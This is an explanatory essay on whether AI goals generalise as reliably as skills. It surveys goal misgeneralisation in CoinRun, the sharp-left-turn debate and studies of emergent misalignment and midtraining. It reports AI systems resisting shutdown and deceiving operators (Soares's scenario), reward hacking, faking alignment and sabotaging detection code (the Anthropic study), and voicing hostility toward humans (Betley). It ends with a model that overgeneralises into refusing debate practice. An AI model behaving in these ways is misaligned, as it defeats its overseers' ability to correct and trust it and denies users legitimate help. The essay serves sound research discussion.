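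The instruction therefore seems to set a task, much as a client sets one for an accountant. The model's tendency to do what people ask, within limits, lasts from one conversation to the next. This is similar to Bostrom's envelope, with the user writing a new letter each time. In Wentworth's terms, the user chooses the goal of an inner search, and training has already set the outermost goal, if the model has one.

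For many purposes, giving the model a task is enough. If the designer just wants drawings for a footbridge, she has no reason to care whether the model wants the bridge for its own sake. The difference matters when her instructions don't cover something. Someone who really wants the bridge will ask about floods without being told, while a model that mainly wants her to approve of its answer may ignore floods if it expects her not to notice. The difference also matters for long projects, because a model that only has a task needs the instruction, or a record of it, until the work is done.

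### Editing what the model brings to every task

Developers usually change the tendencies a model keeps between conversations by training it further, but they can also edit its activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method that uses what they call persona vectors. They had a model answer questions once with instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and once with instructions to avoid it. The persona vector for that trait is the average difference between the two sets of activations. Adding the flattery vector to the model's activations as it writes makes it flatter people more, and subtracting the vector makes it flatter them less.

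Flattery is more a way of acting than a goal, so changing it falls short of making a model want a bridge. But the experiment directly tests whether a designer can change a lasting tendency without affecting ability, and it succeeded only partly. Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait reduced the trait, but it could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chen and colleagues preserved more of the model's ability by adding the unwanted vector during further training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait during training, training put less pressure on the weights to produce it.

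## Do goals carry over to new situations as reliably as skills do?

A designer who gives an agent a goal usually wants it to keep pursuing that goal when its surroundings change. The agent's skills have to keep working too. A robot whose skills fail in an unfamiliar yard might drive into the fence. If its skills carry over but its goal doesn't, it will competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

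### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments designed to show this failure in neural networks. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

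As with the robot whose stream was always at the north end of the yard, an agent that wanted the coin would have earned the same reward in training as one that wanted to go right. Going right seems to have been easier to learn, perhaps because it didn't require recognising a coin.

The agent's goal might instead have been to reach the wall, so the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The training method also used a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The two parts of the agent had learned different goals from the same training, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

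Agents trained on other games made different mistakes. One learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

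To tell goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ (tau), through a new environment. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal R, though perhaps not the intended one. The chance of seeing that path is then

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The other explanation is that the agent was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it, and a similar sum over possible rules gives the chance of the path in that case. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if it scores badly but the explanation with a goal fits better. They tried this on simulated paths across a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that went straight to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% chance of coming from an agent with a goal. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figure was 7%. In a game as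 complicated as CoinRun, there are too many possible goals to add up.

These experiments show that an agent's skills can carry over to a new situation when its goal does not, but they are weak evidence that goals are generally more fragile. The 100,000 levels contained different obstacles, so the agent had to learn to handle obstacles in general. The coin was always at the end, so the agent didn't have to learn to look for coins. If the researchers had moved the coin around and kept the obstacles the same, the agent's skills might have failed to carry over instead.

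Small changes to the training helped a lot. With randomly placed coins in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere. In mazes, however, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and had to make that region quite large before their agents stopped relying on the corner.

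A designer can vary the coin's position only if she thinks to do so, but she may not have to label every new case. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, with no information about reward there, and reports that it correctly went for the coin. If this works more widely, a designer would need examples of the new situations but not the right answer for each.

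### Why goals might fail as skills improve

Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that something similar will happen on a much larger scale. He expects an AI's capabilities to generalise further than its alignment, which is how well its goals match what its designers intended.

The argument starts from the premise that people tend to discover mistakes about facts when they act on them, but may never discover mistakes about goals. If the accountant thinks the river bed is rock and it is mud, her first pier will sink and she will find out. If she plans badly, the work will run late. But suppose the designer wanted a bridge that people could use, and the accountant ended up wanting one that looks good in photographs. She can build it without anything going wrong from her point of view, and nothing about the river will make her want the other kind. Yudkowsky made this point in 2022,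 writing that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at a goal that matches the intended one only in the cases that came up in training. Steve Byrnes quotes the passage in his review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

Soares adds that very different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares good thinking to a well that an improving system slides into from many directions. Good thinking serves any goal, so learning it doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards what people want.

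Soares then imagines a company whose AIs behave well in games and simulations. They follow instructions, let certain characters remove them from the game, avoid stripping the landscape for resources and answer moral questions correctly. Eventually the company trains an AI that can master fields it never practised, such as bioengineering. Soares calls this jump a "sharp left turn". The next step relies on instrumental convergence, because being switched off would stop the AI from achieving almost any goal. The AI can now see this, so it starts to resist being switched off, and to deceive its operators where that helps.

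Soares's main example is human evolution. Our ancestors didn't have to build rockets to survive, yet their descendants reached the Moon. Human skills extended far beyond the conditions that had shaped them, but humans never came to want genetic fitness.

The point about mistakes is convincing, but it leaves out supervisors. A designer who sees the accountant's drawings can object to them, and a person who scores an AI's answers can mark down those that reveal a bad goal. Soares's argument therefore works only if the bad goal stays hidden until the AI is too capable for people to correct.

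Soares's argument about switching an AI off also has a gap. An agent with reason to protect its goals will protect good ones as well as bad ones. If an AI wanted above all to let people switch it off, becoming smarter wouldn't give it a reason to stop wanting that. Soares assumes that training leaves only a shallow habit of allowing shutdown, which the AI drops when it conflicts with something it wants more. That could be true of many training methods, but he mostly asserts it without arguing for it.

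*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* offers some support for his assumption. Training tends to find simple solutions, which helps clever behaviour carry over to new cases, but the essay argues that this simplicity helps good behaviour much less. As Bostrom had also argued, an AI can behave badly even when it understands what its supervisors want.

### What evolution implies for AI training

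In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities grew suddenly but attributes this to culture. Evolution changes genes once a generation, while a brain that makes two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In other animals, nearly all of this learning dies with the animal, but people pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, people reached the Moon because each generation built on what the last had learned, not because a small change to the brain suddenly made them good at everything.

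AI developers have no comparable reserve to draw on, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and throwing away what each has learned.

Pope also denies that people's indifference to genetic fitness is an example of trained goals failing in new situations. In CoinRun, the researchers trained an agent in one kind of level and tested the same agent in another. But nobody grew up on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and then moved to a modern city. People today learned what they like in the modern world. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to train one agent with coins on the right and a new agent with coins somewhere else, and it would be no surprise if the two agents learned different goals.

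Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AIs begin to do AI research or gather their own training data. He worries more about the second possibility, because models get their values mainly from data. But he expects the methods developers use to shape an AI's goals to keep working through such advances. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods. His main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal details, which would include retargeting the search. Most of the eleven advances were improvements in efficiency, such as better ways of choosing a model's size, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if an AI suddenly became able to do things nobody trained it to do.

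In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine that human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and that people deliberately maximised their evolutionary fitness. He argues that everyone would have found this reassuring about AI, so it must be at least a little worrying that neither happened.

He is right that it must count for something, but it may not count for much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that trained goals are generally fragile. She also thinks evolution would have a 90% chance of producing people who ignore fitness if trained goals are fragile, and a 30% chance if they aren't. Seeing such people should raise her estimate that trained goals are fragile from 50% to 75%. But if Pope persuades her that evolution would have an 80% chance of producing them even if trained goals aren't fragile,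 her estimate should rise only to about 53%.

Mowshowitz also thinks AI development resembles culture more than Pope allows. AIs that write training data for their successors would be doing much what people do when they teach their children, and could do it faster. He adds that the success of methods on today's models can't refute a theory that predicts failure only in much more capable ones. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. Soares says that most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived, and that he doesn't find this convenient.

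Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AIs more than they design them, and that what a trained AI wants may be only loosely and unpredictably connected to what its training rewarded. Their example is a taste for sucralose, a sweetener much like Dawkins's saccharin, which would have been hard to predict from people's evolved need for energy-rich food. Pope's account of culture doesn't answer this version of the argument, which doesn't depend on why human abilities grew so fast. His point that people learn their tastes afresh is a better reply.

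Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a closer comparison. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, giving it a learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweetness. She adjusts these until people in Africa behave in ways that help spread their genes, then leaves them alone. In 2025 she returns to find people exploring imaginary worlds in video games, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and using hormonal contraception. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to AI training here, so the comparison accounts for Pope's point that each person learns afresh.

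Ev is surprised mostly by changes that people made themselves. They kept having ideas, discarding the ones that didn't work and building on the rest, which gave them choices she had never planned for. An AI that could do this without human help would keep exposing its own goals to new situations. Byrnes accepts that developers can watch an AI far more closely than Ev watched people, and that this is a big difference. He is still mostly pessimistic, because he doubts that people can keep up with an AI that works things out for itself.

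### Judging is easier than doing

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). People can usually judge whether an outcome is good far more easily than they can bring it about. For example, most people with an opinion on a new bridge couldn't have built it. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. In language models, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a network that already represents the meaning of the text. A system can also deal with uncertainty about whether something is good by assuming it is bad, but caution doesn't make up for uncertainty about how to build a bridge.

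If this is right, a designer can give an AI preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet. Byrnes uses himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one.

Millidge's argument makes it likely that a capable AI will understand what people value, even in unfamiliar situations. Soares expects that too, but he worries about what an AI will want. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to install values in an agent that works partly by habit and partly by planning.

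Good judgement can also fail when an agent searches hard for plans that score well. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is bad but wrongly gets the top score. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers 10,000 is almost certain to. Millidge mentions this danger and notes that in current systems the scorer is usually much less powerful than the network it scores. Being cautious about unfamiliar plans helps only if the scorer can detect that they are unfamiliar.

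### When bad behaviour spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security flaws, and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model didn't give such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

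The effect disappeared when users instead asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The model was still learning to write flawed code, so the flaws can't have caused the hostility by themselves. The hostile model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly insert them.

This result helps both sides. A small amount of narrow training undid much of the good behaviour that the developers had trained into the model, which suggests that this behaviour was fairly shallow. But the model hadn't become more capable, so the result doesn't support Soares's claim that growing ability breaks an AI's goals. The result also shows that a trained tendency can spread far beyond the situations where the model learned it, as Pope and Millidge hope good tendencies will.

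In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit in a way the tests count as a pass. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well-behaved in about half of its answers. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

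The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which uses people's ratings of its answers in conversation to shape its behaviour. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of gap as a neglected problem. Developers train a model's tendencies in one setting and assume they will carry over when software lets the model use tools and act in the world.

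The conversations lacked variety, like CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, and more varied safety training helped here too. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable also helped. It still cheated, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other tasks. This study is better evidence than CoinRun for Soares's worry, because the good behaviour looked sound until the setting changed. The success of simple remedies favours Pope's view that ordinary engineering will fix such problems. The researchers supplied the cheating tricks themselves, so the rates they measured don't show how often this would happen without that help.

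### Can good behaviour spread as well?

Developers have tried to give models good values during midtraining, a stage between the main training on text and the later training in how to behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares a model trained on documents meant to encourage good behaviour with one trained on documents meant to encourage bad behaviour. The two models scored differently on tests close to the training material, but the gap shrank as the tests became less similar to it. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, they scored about the same.

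This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to instil lasting values this way. But the effect of the bad documents faded too, so the result doesn't show that good values are more fragile than bad ones. It also contrasts with the experiment on flawed code, where bad behaviour spread widely. One possible reason is that Betley's model itself practised the bad behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report better results from a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on made-up documents discussing a Model Spec, which is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. They then trained the models on examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which Spec the documents had discussed. The examples fitted more than one set of values, just as the CoinRun levels fitted more than one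 goal.

The method also substantially reduced the models' misconduct as agents, the setting in which Anthropic's safety training had failed. This supports the optimists, since it suggests developers can make values carry over by explaining them as well as rewarding them. The pessimists can reply that the same examples produced different values, so a developer who sees a model behave well in training still can't be sure what it has learned.

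Even a simple value such as honesty can carry over in several ways. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists behaviours that involve it. A model should tell a user the truth even if it will upset them. If it is withholding information, it should say so rather than claim ignorance. But it should also be willing to argue for a position it doesn't hold when a user asks for that as an exercise. A model trained only on the first two behaviours could learn never to say anything it doesn't believe, and then refuse to help a student practise for a debate.
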